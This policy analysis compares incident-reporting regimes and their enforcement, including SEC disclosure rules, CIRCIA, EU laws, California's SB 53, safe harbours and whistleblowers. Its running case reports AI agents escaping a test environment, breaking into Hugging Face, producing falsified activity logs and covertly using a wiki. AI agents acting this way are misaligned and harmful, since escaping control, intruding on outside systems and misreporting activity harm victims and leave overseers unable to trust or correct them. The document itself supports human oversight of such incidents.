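The banks answer that companies would still disclose material incidents under the voluntary Item 8.01. In their letter, they note that filings under the mandatory Item 1.05 more than halved in 2025 while companies made about 50 under Item 8.01, and conclude that the mandatory item is unnecessary. This does not follow, because a company that files voluntarily today knows that it must also decide, without unreasonable delay, whether the incident is material. Without that duty, companies would probably make fewer voluntary filings. The banks also cite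 Regulation FD, an SEC rule against telling favoured investors before everyone else, but a company that tells no investors at all does not break that rule.

Customers gain less from Item 1.05 because they depend mainly on letters required by state breach laws. Some evidence suggests that they benefit from reports to officials. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites Kesari's finding that state laws requiring companies to report breaches to the attorney general reduced identity theft complaints by about 10%. However, some states publish those reports, and victims also receive letters, so the result supports involving a regulator but does not show that keeping reports confidential helps.

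### The SEC's review

Item 1.05 was still in force in December 2026. Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, had opened a review of corporate disclosure in January, complaining of an "avalanche of immaterial information". Fenwick's *SEC Publishes Spring 2026 Reg Flex Agenda* shows that the SEC planned an October proposal to "rationalize disclosure practices". On 13 November the SEC proposed large cuts to executive pay disclosure, as WilmerHale's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Overhaul of Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Requirements* (2026) describes. The SEC's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026) does not list Item 106, which covers annual cyber risk disclosures, among the sections it would amend.

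The SEC may cut back its cyber rules next. Hester Peirce, who voted against them in 2023, now belongs to the majority, and Commissioner Mark Uyeda has suggested simplifying Item 106, according to Mondaq's *SEC Soliciting Comments on Potential Deregulation of Public Company Disclosures*. But repeal would require a formal proposal, public comment and another vote, so Item 1.05 will probably survive well into 2027. An equivalent for AI is unlikely. In their letter, the banks note with approval that Atkins declined in December 2025 to require specific disclosures about AI risks, on the grounds that general rules already cover anything material.

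### What happens after a confidential report

The American banking agencies have the simplest system. Their rule requires a bank to report within 36 hours an event that has done actual harm to a computer system or its data and has materially disrupted the bank or is reasonably likely to do so. The disruption must affect services to a material portion of customers, a business line whose failure would cause the bank a material loss, or an operation whose failure would threaten the country's financial stability. The bank can report by telephone or email, with no set form. Such a brief report works because bank supervisors already know the institution and can demand whatever else they need.

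CIRCIA would create a similar channel for about 316,000 organisations, according to an estimate reported in *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (Poireault, 2026). CISA published a draft rule in April 2024 but missed the legal deadline of October 2025 for the final rule, then two later targets. It sent the final rule to the White House on 1 October 2026, and the rule was still awaiting approval on 10 November, according to Mascellino. Until the rule takes effect, reporting incidents to CISA is voluntary for everyone except federal civilian agencies.

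Under CIRCIA, officials may not use a company's report as evidence in enforcement action against it, and the public cannot obtain the report through a freedom of information request. Officials can still take action over the incident itself using other evidence. If a company fails to report and CISA issues a subpoena, the company's answers are not protected, so companies have a reason to report before they are asked. The draft rule would also require them to keep logs and other records for two years, which would let officials check a report long after the incident.

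European law is more explicit about what the authority must do in return:

| Law | What the authority does with a report | What it passes on in summary |
|---|---|---|
| NIS2 | Replies to the company, within 24 hours of the early warning where possible, and offers guidance on request | Anonymised figures to ENISA every three months |
| DORA | Acknowledges the report and may send feedback | A yearly account of the number of major incidents, their effects and their costs |
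| Cyber Resilience Act | Passes the report to response teams in other countries where the product is sold, unless security reasons justify a delay | A report on trends every two years, the first due by September 2028 |

NIS2 gives companies something in return for reporting. The Cyber Resilience Act's first summary could appear two years after manufacturers began reporting, which would be too late to help anyone judge the first months of reporting.

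ENISA's older summaries of telecommunications incidents show some of what can be learned from aggregated reports. National authorities reported 168 incidents to ENISA for 2021, and system failures caused 59% of them. Press coverage, which concentrates on hackers, would have suggested a different priority. But outsiders cannot tell from the total how many incidents went unreported or what any operator did wrong.

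Researchers can sometimes measure under-reporting. Wei and Heim cite a study estimating that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reached the US aviation regulator's databases. Coverage was high partly because at least ten other systems supplemented the regulator's main one, so an air traffic controller might report a collision that an airline had overlooked. In breach reporting, by contrast, Kesari found that where state law exempted encrypted data, companies did not report thefts in which the intruder had also taken the encryption key. Complaints fell further in states that closed this loophole.

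Authorities can also fail to use the reports they receive. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the Defense Department's handling of more than 12,000 cyber incidents since 2015. It found in 2022 that the department's reporting system often held incomplete information, and that officials could not always show that they had told the right leaders about critical incidents. Outsiders could not have noticed these problems before the auditors did. This is a general weakness of confidential systems, whereas anyone can criticise a poor report that a company files publicly under Item 1.05.

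### One incident, many forms

Wei and Heim cite a federal count of at least 45 cyber reporting requirements across 22 agencies. According to Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization*, industry representatives at a 2026 Government Accountability Office panel complained that one incident at a utility could require reports to several agencies, each with its own deadline and definition of an incident. Staff have to prepare these reports while they are responding to the incident, and officials cannot easily combine reports that use different definitions.

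Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, has promised that the final CIRCIA rule will fit with existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). Companies cannot yet check this. *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, by the law firm Wiley, said in October that the text was not public and advised companies to press the White House about duplication while they still could.

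In November 2025, the European Commission proposed letting companies submit one report through an entry point run by ENISA, which would send the relevant parts to the authorities responsible for NIS2, the GDPR, DORA and other laws. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center already works in a similar way, taking reports of oil spills, rail accidents and suspicious activity at sea and passing each to the right agency. A single entry point would reduce duplicate filing, but a bank would still have to apply DORA's thresholds and the GDPR's test of risk to people separately to decide whether an incident must be reported.

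Repealing Item 1.05 would do little to reduce duplication, because the confidential reporting duties cause most of it. The banks would still have at least ten of those duties.

### What nine industries found

Wei and Heim compared incident reporting in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. Among other things, they asked whether it matters if the body that receives a report can punish the company that sent it.

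Incident reports are used both to hold companies accountable and to learn why accidents happen, and these purposes conflict. Accountability requires names, compulsion and penalties, but learning depends on people admitting mistakes, which they do more readily when nobody will fine them. Wei and Heim found few systems that achieved both. Regulators usually run the compulsory systems for serious harm, while bodies without enforcement powers collect voluntary reports about smaller problems. Regulators may also have a motive to discourage reports, since a long list of accidents reflects badly on them.

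The best-known voluntary system is the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The aviation regulator pays for it, but NASA runs it and removes names before passing reports on. With some exceptions, the regulator cannot use the reports to penalise anyone. The system has received more than two million reports since the 1970s and has uncovered hazards that no other source revealed.

American railways copied the design, again with NASA in charge, but it failed. Only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some left because they thought the system did not work. So a trusted recipient is not enough. Aviation's regulator had also involved the industry early in the design and ran other voluntary programmes with labour unions.

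AI looks more like rail. Developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share data about their models, and the industry has almost no unions. Wei and Heim also warn that copying the close relationship between aviation's regulator and the airlines could let AI developers capture the agency that oversees them. There are so few frontier developers that if one refused to take part, a large share of the evidence could be lost. A voluntary system would therefore be a poor substitute for mandatory reports of serious AI incidents, though it could add to them. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. If AI is similar, a law that covers only disasters will miss most of what developers could teach each other.

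The state AI laws may show whether AI developers also care who receives their reports. Illinois, unlike California, sends reports to its attorney general, who could sue the developers. If developers report doubtful cases more freely in California despite its weaker deadline, that would suggest the recipient matters to them.

### Hugging Face in Brussels and Sacramento

According to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a GovAI policy brief by Zaheed Kara, OpenAI notified EU authorities of the Hugging Face breach, while California officials decided that the incident fell below their reporting threshold. As a result, the two governments had very different opportunities to act on it.

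Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from a developer of general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and ask the developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the European market. It can also fine a developer that refuses. Withdrawal would have had limited use here, because one of the models behind the breach had never been released. Demanding the logs and the design of the test environment would have been more useful.

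The Commission may do all this when it receives a notice, but it is not required to. Kara points out that EU rules do not require an independent investigation or routine sharing of lessons with other developers. If the Commission learned how the agents escaped and kept the explanation to itself, another developer could make the same mistake.

If California had received a report, SB 53 would have let officials share it with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, after weighing the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety. That list does not include other AI developers or the company the agents attacked. Hugging Face already knew about the intrusion, but a victim that had not noticed one could remain unaware of it even after several government offices had read the report.

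Confidential reporting has also done little to inform the public about AI incidents. According to Kara, people have learned of recent incidents from outside researchers, government evaluators, and voluntary statements by developers and victims, rather than through the reporting laws.

### Which facts need to stay secret

Secrecy protects particular facts for a particular time, and most of what the public would want to know about an AI incident is not dangerous:

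| Fact | Reason for secrecy | When it could become public |
|---|---|---|
| An unrepaired software flaw | Attackers could use it | After the repair |
| The exact method by which a model got past its controls | People could repeat it | Perhaps never in full, though a general description is safe |
| The name of an affected organisation | It may still be securing its systems | After it has done so |
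| Details of how the model was trained | Competitors could copy them | Only if they explain the incident |
| Dates of discovery and of warnings to victims | None | At once |
| Which safeguards were switched off, in general terms | Usually none | At once |
| How many past runs the developer searched | None | At once |

A developer's right to keep an incident secret should end on a set date rather than when it has fixed the cause. Wei and Heim note that developers can patch security flaws, while unsafe behaviour is a matter of probability and harder to remove. For example, a model that deceives its overseers once in 10,000 runs may still do so once in 50,000 after more training. If secrecy lasted until the cause was fixed, the developer might never have to publish anything.

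### Safe harbours

Fear of liability is among the most common reasons people give for not reporting incidents, according to Wei and Heim. In one survey they cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report an incident if lawyers could not obtain the report for a lawsuit. Some might not follow through, but this protection would still give them an incentive to report.

Suppose a developer discovers that its model has damaged an outside company, which does not know who was responsible. A lawsuit would cost the developer $50 million. The company has a 20% chance of finding out on its own, and the fine for not reporting is $1 million.

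| | If the report can be used in court | If only independent evidence counts |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of reporting | $50 million | 20% × $50 million = $10 million |
| Expected cost of hiding | 20% × $51 million = $10.2 million | 20% × $51 million = $10.2 million |

Without protection, hiding the incident is much cheaper than reporting it, and only a fine above $200 million would change that. A fine of $1 million is just enough if the report is protected. The example assumes that a report leads straight to a lawsuit and has no other cost. Neither assumption is quite true, but the example shows why it is bad to combine weak penalties with no safe harbour. SB 53 has weak penalties and no safe harbour, since its secrecy rules do not stop anyone from using a report as evidence.

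In the same example, the victim's expected compensation from an honest developer falls from $50 million to $10 million. The loss is worse with AI than with most products because the developer usually holds nearly all the evidence. Under Representative Moran's bill, a victim could still win by proving the case independently, but that would be hard for a company that has never seen the developer's logs.

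CIRCIA offers a better model because it protects the report and leaves the underlying facts open to investigation. A court could then order the developer to produce its logs, even though nobody could quote its report to the regulator. Reporting is therefore less attractive than the right-hand column suggests, since a victim who has heard of the incident can look for proof. NIS2 is similarly modest, providing only that reporting does not itself increase a company's liability. The protection should lapse if the report is late or false, or if the developer has not warned the victims.

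All of these arrangements depend on records. Wei and Heim cite research suggesting that companies that fear lawsuits may deliberately write less down. A safe harbour does little to help investigators if the logs no longer exist. Kara therefore recommends specifying what data developers must preserve, as well as trying out safe harbours for early and candid reports.

The banks have asked the SEC for a different kind of protection if it keeps Item 1.05. American securities law shields some predictions from lawsuits if they later prove wrong, and the banks want the SEC to confirm that this covers statements about an incident's scope, impact and repairs. That is reasonable for an estimate of future losses, such as Coinbase's, but less so for scope, because a statement about which files an intruder has already taken is not a prediction.

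### Telling officials first and the public later

The most common way for governments to combine the two kinds of report is a confidential report followed by statistics, as in NIS2, DORA and the state AI laws. This works well for telecommunications, where 168 incidents in a year make a useful sample, but poorly for frontier AI, which has too few incidents to anonymise.

Aviation's practice of publishing individual accounts without names would have the same problem if applied to AI incidents. Thousands of pilots could have written a given report about a confusing runway, but readers would quickly work out who was involved in an account of several hundred agents breaking into an AI platform.

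Item 1.05, by contrast, makes disclosure the default and delay the exception. Some version of that delay would suit AI incidents, but the developer would have to get approval within days, when it may not yet know whether publication is dangerous.

A confidential notice followed by a named public account by a fixed date would avoid most of these problems. Security researchers have long handled software flaws this way. They tell the manufacturer privately and publish after a set period, often 90 days, which gives the manufacturer time to fix the flaw and a reason not to delay. For an AI incident, the developer would notify the regulator and the affected organisations within 72 hours. The public account would follow once those organisations had secured their systems, and no later than 90 days after the notice. A regulator could withhold a specific dangerous detail for longer if it published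 its reason, but it could not keep the incident itself secret.

In the Medicare case, the outer limit would have required OpenAI to publish an account by 13 November. This would have changed little, since the breach became public in September. The limit would matter much more for an incident that no outsider had noticed, which today can remain in a government file indefinitely.

Near misses need lighter reporting rules, because having to publish dozens of separate accounts would give developers a strong reason to stop looking for them. A body without enforcement powers could receive the reports and publish the technical lessons every few months. Members of Congress have proposed voluntary AI reporting to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets standards and cannot fine anyone. The railways' experience suggests that developers might ignore a purely voluntary scheme,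 so the law could require them to report near misses. It could also bar the institute from passing the reports to enforcers, except in cases of immediate danger. Developers would also try to label serious incidents as near misses, which a regulator could discourage by excluding from the protected channel any incident that reached an outside organisation's systems.

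## Who checks the reports

Rules that separate serious incidents from near misses work only if someone can tell when a developer has misclassified an incident or reported nothing. An official can see that a report is late or vague, but can learn of an unreported incident only from another source, such as a victim, an auditor or an employee who talks.

### What detection is worth

Suppose an incident will cost a company $20 million in lawsuits and lost customers if it becomes known. If the company hides the incident and gets caught, it still loses the $20 million and also pays a penalty. Let p be the chance that it gets caught and F the penalty in millions of dollars. Hiding the incident costs p × (20 + F) on average, so reporting is cheaper only if p exceeds 20 ÷ (20 + F).

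| Penalty | Example | Reporting is cheaper if the chance of detection exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | The maximum under California's SB 53 | 95% |
| $4 million | The largest SEC penalty in the SolarWinds settlements | 83% |
| $30 million | A 30-day violation under the proposed FRONTIER Act | 40% |
| $100 million | The GDPR's 2% ceiling for a company with $5 billion in turnover | 17% |

The penalty has to exceed $80 million for reporting to make financial sense if the chance of detection is 20%, but only $20 million if the chance is 50%. Better detection can therefore encourage reporting as much as a fourfold increase in the fine.

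Managers also risk their own liberty and careers. In 2022, a jury convicted Joe Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, for concealing a breach, and a judge sentenced him to three years' probation. The threat of prosecution may persuade an executive to report an incident that the company would profit from hiding, but only if the executive thinks someone might find out.

### The SolarWinds settlements

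In 2020, hackers whom the US government linked to Russian intelligence inserted malicious code into updates of Orion, SolarWinds' network management software. The SEC later investigated what affected companies had told investors. In October 2024, it announced that four of them would pay a total of nearly $7 million, without admitting or denying its findings, according to Miller Nash's *Cybersecurity Transparency Under Fire*. Infosecurity Magazine's *SEC Charges Tech Firms Over Misleading SolarWinds Hack Disclosures* lists the individual penalties.

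| Company | What it told investors | What it knew, according to the SEC | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unisys | Cyberattacks were a hypothetical risk | It had suffered two intrusions linked to SolarWinds, and the attacker had taken gigabytes of data | $4 million |
| Avaya | The attacker had accessed a "limited number" of emails | The attacker had also accessed at least 145 files in its cloud storage | $1 million |
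| Check Point | Generic warnings about intrusions | It had suffered one | $995,000 |
| Mimecast | It had suffered an attack | The nature of the stolen code and the number of encrypted credentials the attacker had accessed, both of which it left out | $990,000 |

The SEC accused the companies of negligence, which is easier to prove than deceit. Three had learned of the intrusions in 2020 and Mimecast in 2021, according to Security Affairs' *SEC fined 4 companies for misleading disclosures*, so the penalties came more than two and a half years later. Commissioners Peirce and Uyeda dissented, accusing the SEC of making rules through enforcement and relying on immaterial details, according to Fenwick's *The SEC is Cracking Down on Misleading Cybersecurity Disclosure*.

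The SEC found these cases by starting from a known attack and looking for its victims. It caught a late report in a similar way at Intercontinental Exchange, which owns the New York Stock Exchange. A separate rule requires exchanges to tell the SEC about intrusions immediately, and the company's subsidiaries did not do this in 2021. SEC staff contacted them while looking into similar software flaws, and in May 2024 the company agreed to pay $10 million. This method works when many companies share a flaw, but it would not find an attack that exploited a weakness at only one company.

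### The case against SolarWinds

The SEC also sued SolarWinds and its chief information security officer, Timothy Brown, in October 2023. It accused them of lying about the company's security, in its first suit against an individual over a cyber incident, according to Morrison Foerster's *The SEC Backs Down in Landmark Cybersecurity Enforcement Case Against SolarWinds*.

In July 2024, a federal judge threw out most of the case. He rejected the SEC's claims about the Form 8-K in which SolarWinds first disclosed the hack, because he thought they relied on hindsight and speculation. He allowed a narrower fraud claim about the company's earlier security statements to proceed. The parties told the court in July 2025 that they had settled in principle, but in November the SEC dropped the case permanently. In its notice, *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), the SEC wrote that the decision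 "does not necessarily reflect" its position on other cases. McGuireWoods' *SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark Enforcement Action Against SolarWinds and Its CISO* (2025) notes that the court filing does not explain what had changed since July.

CFO Dive reported in December 2024 that Item 1.05 had produced no enforcement action in its first year. The four SolarWinds settlements concerned incidents that predated the rule. A first case has looked less likely since then, because two of the rule's original opponents now help run the SEC and the judge's ruling makes early incident reports harder to challenge.

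The SEC would also struggle to prove that a company took unreasonably long to decide that an incident was material. Amgen's 27 days became known only because it sent a separate letter to patients. Comparing a company's report with one it made to someone else is one of the few ways to check it, and the overlapping reporting duties that companies complain about make this possible.

### European fines

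European regulators have fined companies for late and incomplete breach reports under the GDPR:

| Company | Fault | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter (2020) | Reported about two days late and kept poor records of the breach | €450,000 |
| Booking.com (2021) | Reported 22 days late | €475,000 |
| Meta (2024) | Left required information out of its report on the 2018 Facebook breach | €8 million |
| Meta (2024) | Kept poor records of the same breach | €3 million |

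The Irish regulator had proposed an even smaller fine for Twitter, but other European authorities objected and the European Data Protection Board told it to raise the amount. The final fine was still under 1% of the maximum, which was 2% of Twitter's worldwide turnover. Meta's two fines for reporting failures made up €11 million of a €251 million total. The rest was for the design of the system that the attackers exploited, so regulators treated the bad report as much less serious than the bad security.

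All these companies had reported the breaches themselves. A company that notices it has missed the deadline may reasonably fear that a late report will attract a fine and that silence probably won't. Regulators can counter this only by punishing concealment far more heavily than delay. In 2018 the Dutch authority fined Uber €600,000 for a breach that it had hidden for about a year, only 26% more than Booking.com later paid for a delay of 22 days. (The Uber fine came under an older law with a lower ceiling.)

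NIS2 allows fines of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for the most important organisations, while DORA largely leaves penalties to member states. Both laws are too new to have produced a comparable set of decisions. In May 2025 the European Commission was still pressing 19 member states to finish writing NIS2 into national law.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board

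President Biden created the US Cyber Safety Review Board by executive order in 2021. It looked for the causes of cyber incidents, as air accident investigators do for crashes, whereas regulators mostly look for violations. Its members were federal officials and private security experts. It could not fine anyone or compel anyone to hand over documents, so it depended on companies' cooperation.

The Cyber Safety Review Board's most important report, published in April 2024, examined how hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read email at 22 organisations, including the State Department. The board found that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that its security culture was inadequate. The State Department noticed the hackers before Microsoft did.

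The board also caught an error in Microsoft's public account. In September 2023, Microsoft published an explanation of how the hackers probably got the key. By November it had acknowledged to the board that part of the explanation was wrong, but it didn't correct it until March 2024, after the board had asked about it repeatedly. A regulator that filed the original account without checking it would have kept the error on record.

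The board's weakness was its dependence on the administration in power. Biden ordered it to begin with the SolarWinds attack, but it never reviewed that attack. In January 2025, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including this board, which was then investigating the Chinese hacking of American telephone companies.

### The inquiry at OpenAI

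No such board existed for AI when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so OpenAI chose its own outside investigators. Two staff members from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety nonprofits, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They took no payment from OpenAI, according to METR (2026). A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, a post about the inquiry, pointed out that OpenAI had planned for two days but invited them back twice to examine more data.

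OpenAI limited the investigators to 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, according to Mission Local, and they concentrated on the last seven days. They agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how extensive its security failures were, or how well it had investigated and repaired them. The investigation also excluded earlier incidents during training and a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

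These limits excluded much of what METR had wanted to know. In July it had proposed that investigators establish which safeguards were active, whether particular training had encouraged the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned fixes would work, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The inquiry could reveal a lot about the agents but very little about the company. Even so, its 91-page report disclosed the falsified activity logs.

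Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI published its own 37-page account on the same day. That account, *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, says that outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, validated OpenAI's key findings. A company can get honest answers from checkers it hires, but it also chooses the questions.

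### California's investigation

At the hearing on the breach in August, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". She also said it was well known that no frontier company had met the law's reporting thresholds when it passed, so a lack of reports is weak evidence of whether companies are complying.

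Attorney General Rob Bonta had more power to find out. He subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026) and sued the company on 16 November. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

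OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by mid-October. If all 19 are among the 80, more than 60 were still unpublished. The two counts may use different definitions, and some of the 80 may have been trivial. But the public learned of the larger number only because an official with legal powers asked for it.

Those powers have limits. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major developer has found (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

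The complaint's first page cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. Bonta can pursue those claims whether or not SB 53 required a report, but a lawsuit is a slow way to learn what happened. OpenAI also has more reason to guard its records now that the state is seeking penalties.

### Kara's proposals

Zaheed Kara's GovAI brief of September 2026 recommends adding more of this checking to the reporting laws, through independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. The Hugging Face inquiry suggests that such a law should have the regulator, not the developer, choose the investigators and set their scope. The investigators should be free to examine what managers knew, as the Cyber Safety Review Board did at Microsoft.

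He also wants more reliable ways to tell whose agent did something. If OpenAI had not come forward after the Hugging Face breach, a regulator might have had a victim's report but no developer's report to compare it to. One partial solution is to make agents identify themselves when they connect to outside systems. A misbehaving agent might evade this, so developers would also need their own records of outgoing connections.

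Attribution would let a regulator estimate how much developers leave out. Suppose developers report 20 intrusions by their agents, victims and researchers report 10, and 4 appear on both lists. Developers have reported 40% of the intrusions that outsiders found. If they report the same share of all intrusions, the total is 20 ÷ 0.4 = 50, of which 24 appear on neither list. The real number would probably be higher, because conspicuous intrusions are more likely to appear on both lists.

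Checking a report requires records. After the breach, a coalition of 15 states demanded transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. City & State PA (2026) reported that the attorneys general asked the company to preserve material about the model and the discovery of the incident. Some useful records could already have been lost by then. Kara's list of what developers must keep would apply before an incident. It would also limit sparse record-keeping, which industry leaders feared the SEC's case against SolarWinds would encourage, according to American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit*.

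Finally, Kara recommends that developers plan how to fix failures and that someone check whether they did. Checking a fix can take many tests because a model may misbehave only rarely. If a model misbehaved once in 10,000 runs before the fix, it takes about 30,000 clean runs under the same conditions to be 95% confident that the rate has fallen at all. A developer would learn almost nothing from 100 clean runs.

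### Cost, secrecy and expertise

METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months. Ten investigators working for three months at $40,000 a month each would cost $1.2 million, or 0.24% of annual revenue for a developer just above SB 53's $500 million threshold. Such a developer could afford that for a serious incident but not for every near miss. For the rest, METR suggests narrower initial inquiries. Regular audits could also compare a sample of a developer's logs with its reports. *Congress moves at tech pace* lists independent audits among the FRONTIER Act's requirements.

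Confidentiality is a more serious objection. METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search training data, and a leak could expose trade secrets or help someone misuse a model. The OpenAI inquiry partly addressed this risk by keeping the investigators on the premises and letting the company redact their report. According to beSpacific (2026), the investigators then stated publicly that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they had noted it. A regulator could require the same statement and keep an unredacted copy.

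Expertise may be the hardest of the three to find. Ziosi and colleagues write that the developers hold much of the relevant technical knowledge and that California needs more capacity to evaluate models. By the time their report appeared, one of its writers had gone to work for California's Office of Emergency Services, another for Anthropic, and one of its advisers for OpenAI. Bonta was already building an AI accountability programme in February, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026), but a state will find it hard to match the developers' salaries.

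Governments could rely on METR and similar groups instead, but there are few of them and they depend on developers for access. METR has run pilot projects with five of the largest developers and gives technical support to the EU's AI Office. Any of those developers could decline to invite it back after a harsh report. A legal right of access would remove that threat. States could also share the cost of a permanent team, since the same few developers operate in all of them.

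## Whistleblowers as a second source

An outside investigation usually starts only after somebody hears about an incident. Employees can know earlier, and they can supply what a company's report leaves out: incidents that managers judged not reportable, the day the company really found out, and facts that its lawyers removed.

The discovery date matters in the Hugging Face case. In its lawsuit, the California Department of Justice says OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it, days after the attack. The state alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" earlier signs that agents were leaving the test environment. Ignoring a warning is much worse than missing it, and the engineers who received the alerts would know which OpenAI did.

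Insiders have already filled one such gap. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that after the Hugging Face breach, Representatives Pat Ryan and Greg Casar asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and that Ryan said the company refused to answer. OpenAI employees later told Reuters that the company had known about the DseWiki episode for weeks. The outside researchers who found the wiki had only indirect evidence that OpenAI knew. The agents' activity had stopped abruptly after visitors connected to the company appeared on the site.

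### The SEC's programme, step by step

Congress created the SEC's whistleblower programme in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, after the financial crisis. It pays people for information about violations of securities law, such as misleading investors about a cyberattack.

Anyone can send a tip, alone or with others, even if they don't work for the company or live in the United States. To earn an award, they must volunteer the information before the authorities ask for it, and it must come from their own knowledge or analysis. Directors, officers and compliance staff usually cannot collect awards for what they learn through those roles, but there are exceptions, including one for people who reported internally at least 120 days earlier. An engineer who saw an intrusion in the logs would normally qualify.

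A whistleblower can stay anonymous by filing through a lawyer. The SEC generally may not reveal information that could identify the person, but it can share the tip with other authorities and may have to disclose it to a defendant in court.

If the tip leads to a successful case with penalties above $1 million, the whistleblower can claim 10% to 30% of the money collected. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), the agency starts from 30% when the award would be $5 million or less and nothing counts against the claimant. In larger cases, it pays more for significant information, help during the investigation and using the company's internal channels first. It pays less to people who took part in the misconduct or waited too long to report it, and it cut eight awards for delay in fiscal year 2025. The award money comes from penalties that other offenders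 have paid.

In fiscal 2025 the SEC awarded more than $60 million to 48 people and denied awards to 275. It awarded over $88 million to 25 people during part of the following year, according to Whistleblower Network News.

Cyber cases often fall below the threshold. Of the four SolarWinds penalties, only Unisys's, at $4 million, was above it. A Unisys insider could have received up to $1.2 million, but insiders at the other three companies would have received nothing unless the SEC had combined the cases.

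Dodd-Frank also lets a whistleblower sue an employer for retaliation and recover double back pay. In *Digital Realty v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court limited that right to people who have reported to the SEC. An employee of a listed company who reported only to a manager has to rely on the older Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which requires a complaint to the Labor Department within 180 days.

An SEC rule bars anyone from using a confidentiality agreement to stop people from reporting to the agency. The SEC has enforced it against unlisted companies too, so it could apply to OpenAI. In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's confidentiality agreements violated federal protections, according to AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers.

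### Zatko and Twitter

Peiter Zatko, a hacker known as Mudge, became Twitter's head of security in November 2020, a few months after intruders took over the accounts of Barack Obama and other celebrities. Twitter fired him in January 2022. That July, with help from the nonprofit Whistleblower Aid, he sent disclosures to the SEC, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department. CNN and the *Washington Post* published them on 23 August.

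Zatko alleged that Twitter had about one security incident a week serious enough to require a report to a government agency. He said that about half the staff could access the live systems that held users' data, and that about half of the company's 500,000 servers ran outdated or otherwise non-compliant software. He accused executives of misleading the board about these weaknesses, and he accused Twitter of breaking a 2011 settlement in which it had promised the FTC better security. He also said the Indian government had forced the company to employ one of its agents.

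Twitter replied that it had fired Zatko for poor performance and ineffective leadership, and called his account a false narrative full of inaccuracies. Its shares fell about 7% on the day of publication. Zatko testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee on 13 September. Elon Musk was trying to abandon his $44 billion purchase of Twitter and added the allegations to his court case, but completed the purchase in October before any judge ruled on them. No regulator has announced a penalty based on Zatko's disclosures.

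The weekly rate is the most useful allegation for judging incident reports. A regulator that receives one report at a time cannot tell whether the company has left others out, but it can compare a claimed rate of about 50 a year with its own files. Zatko could estimate the rate because he ran the whole security department. Few employees see that much, and few could afford to speak as he did. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Twitter had agreed in June 2022 to pay him about $7 million over lost compensation. The agreement barred him from speaking publicly about his time there but, as the law requires, allowed him to report to the government.

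Twitter had fired Zatko, which gave him a reason to resent the company, and a possible award gave him a financial interest in a large penalty. Documents are therefore more useful to an investigator than an insider's general judgement of the company.

### A hidden breach and a false whistleblower

Insiders also exposed an intrusion at OpenAI. In early 2023 a hacker got into the company's internal messaging system and took details about the design of its technology. Executives told the staff and the board but not the public or the FBI, because they believed the hacker had taken no customer data and had no links to a foreign government. The *New York Times* revealed the breach in July 2024, citing two people who knew of it. OpenAI had no general duty to disclose the breach, and SB 53 would not have required a report either, since nobody was hurt.

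A similar report about Ubiquiti, a maker of network equipment, turned out to be a fraud. In January 2021 the company disclosed that someone might have accessed customers' data. In March an anonymous insider told the press that Ubiquiti was playing down a catastrophic breach, and its shares fell about 20%, losing more than $4 billion in market value. The insider was Nickolas Sharp, an engineer who had stolen the data himself and demanded about $2 million to return it. He later pleaded guilty, and a judge sentenced him to six years in prison.

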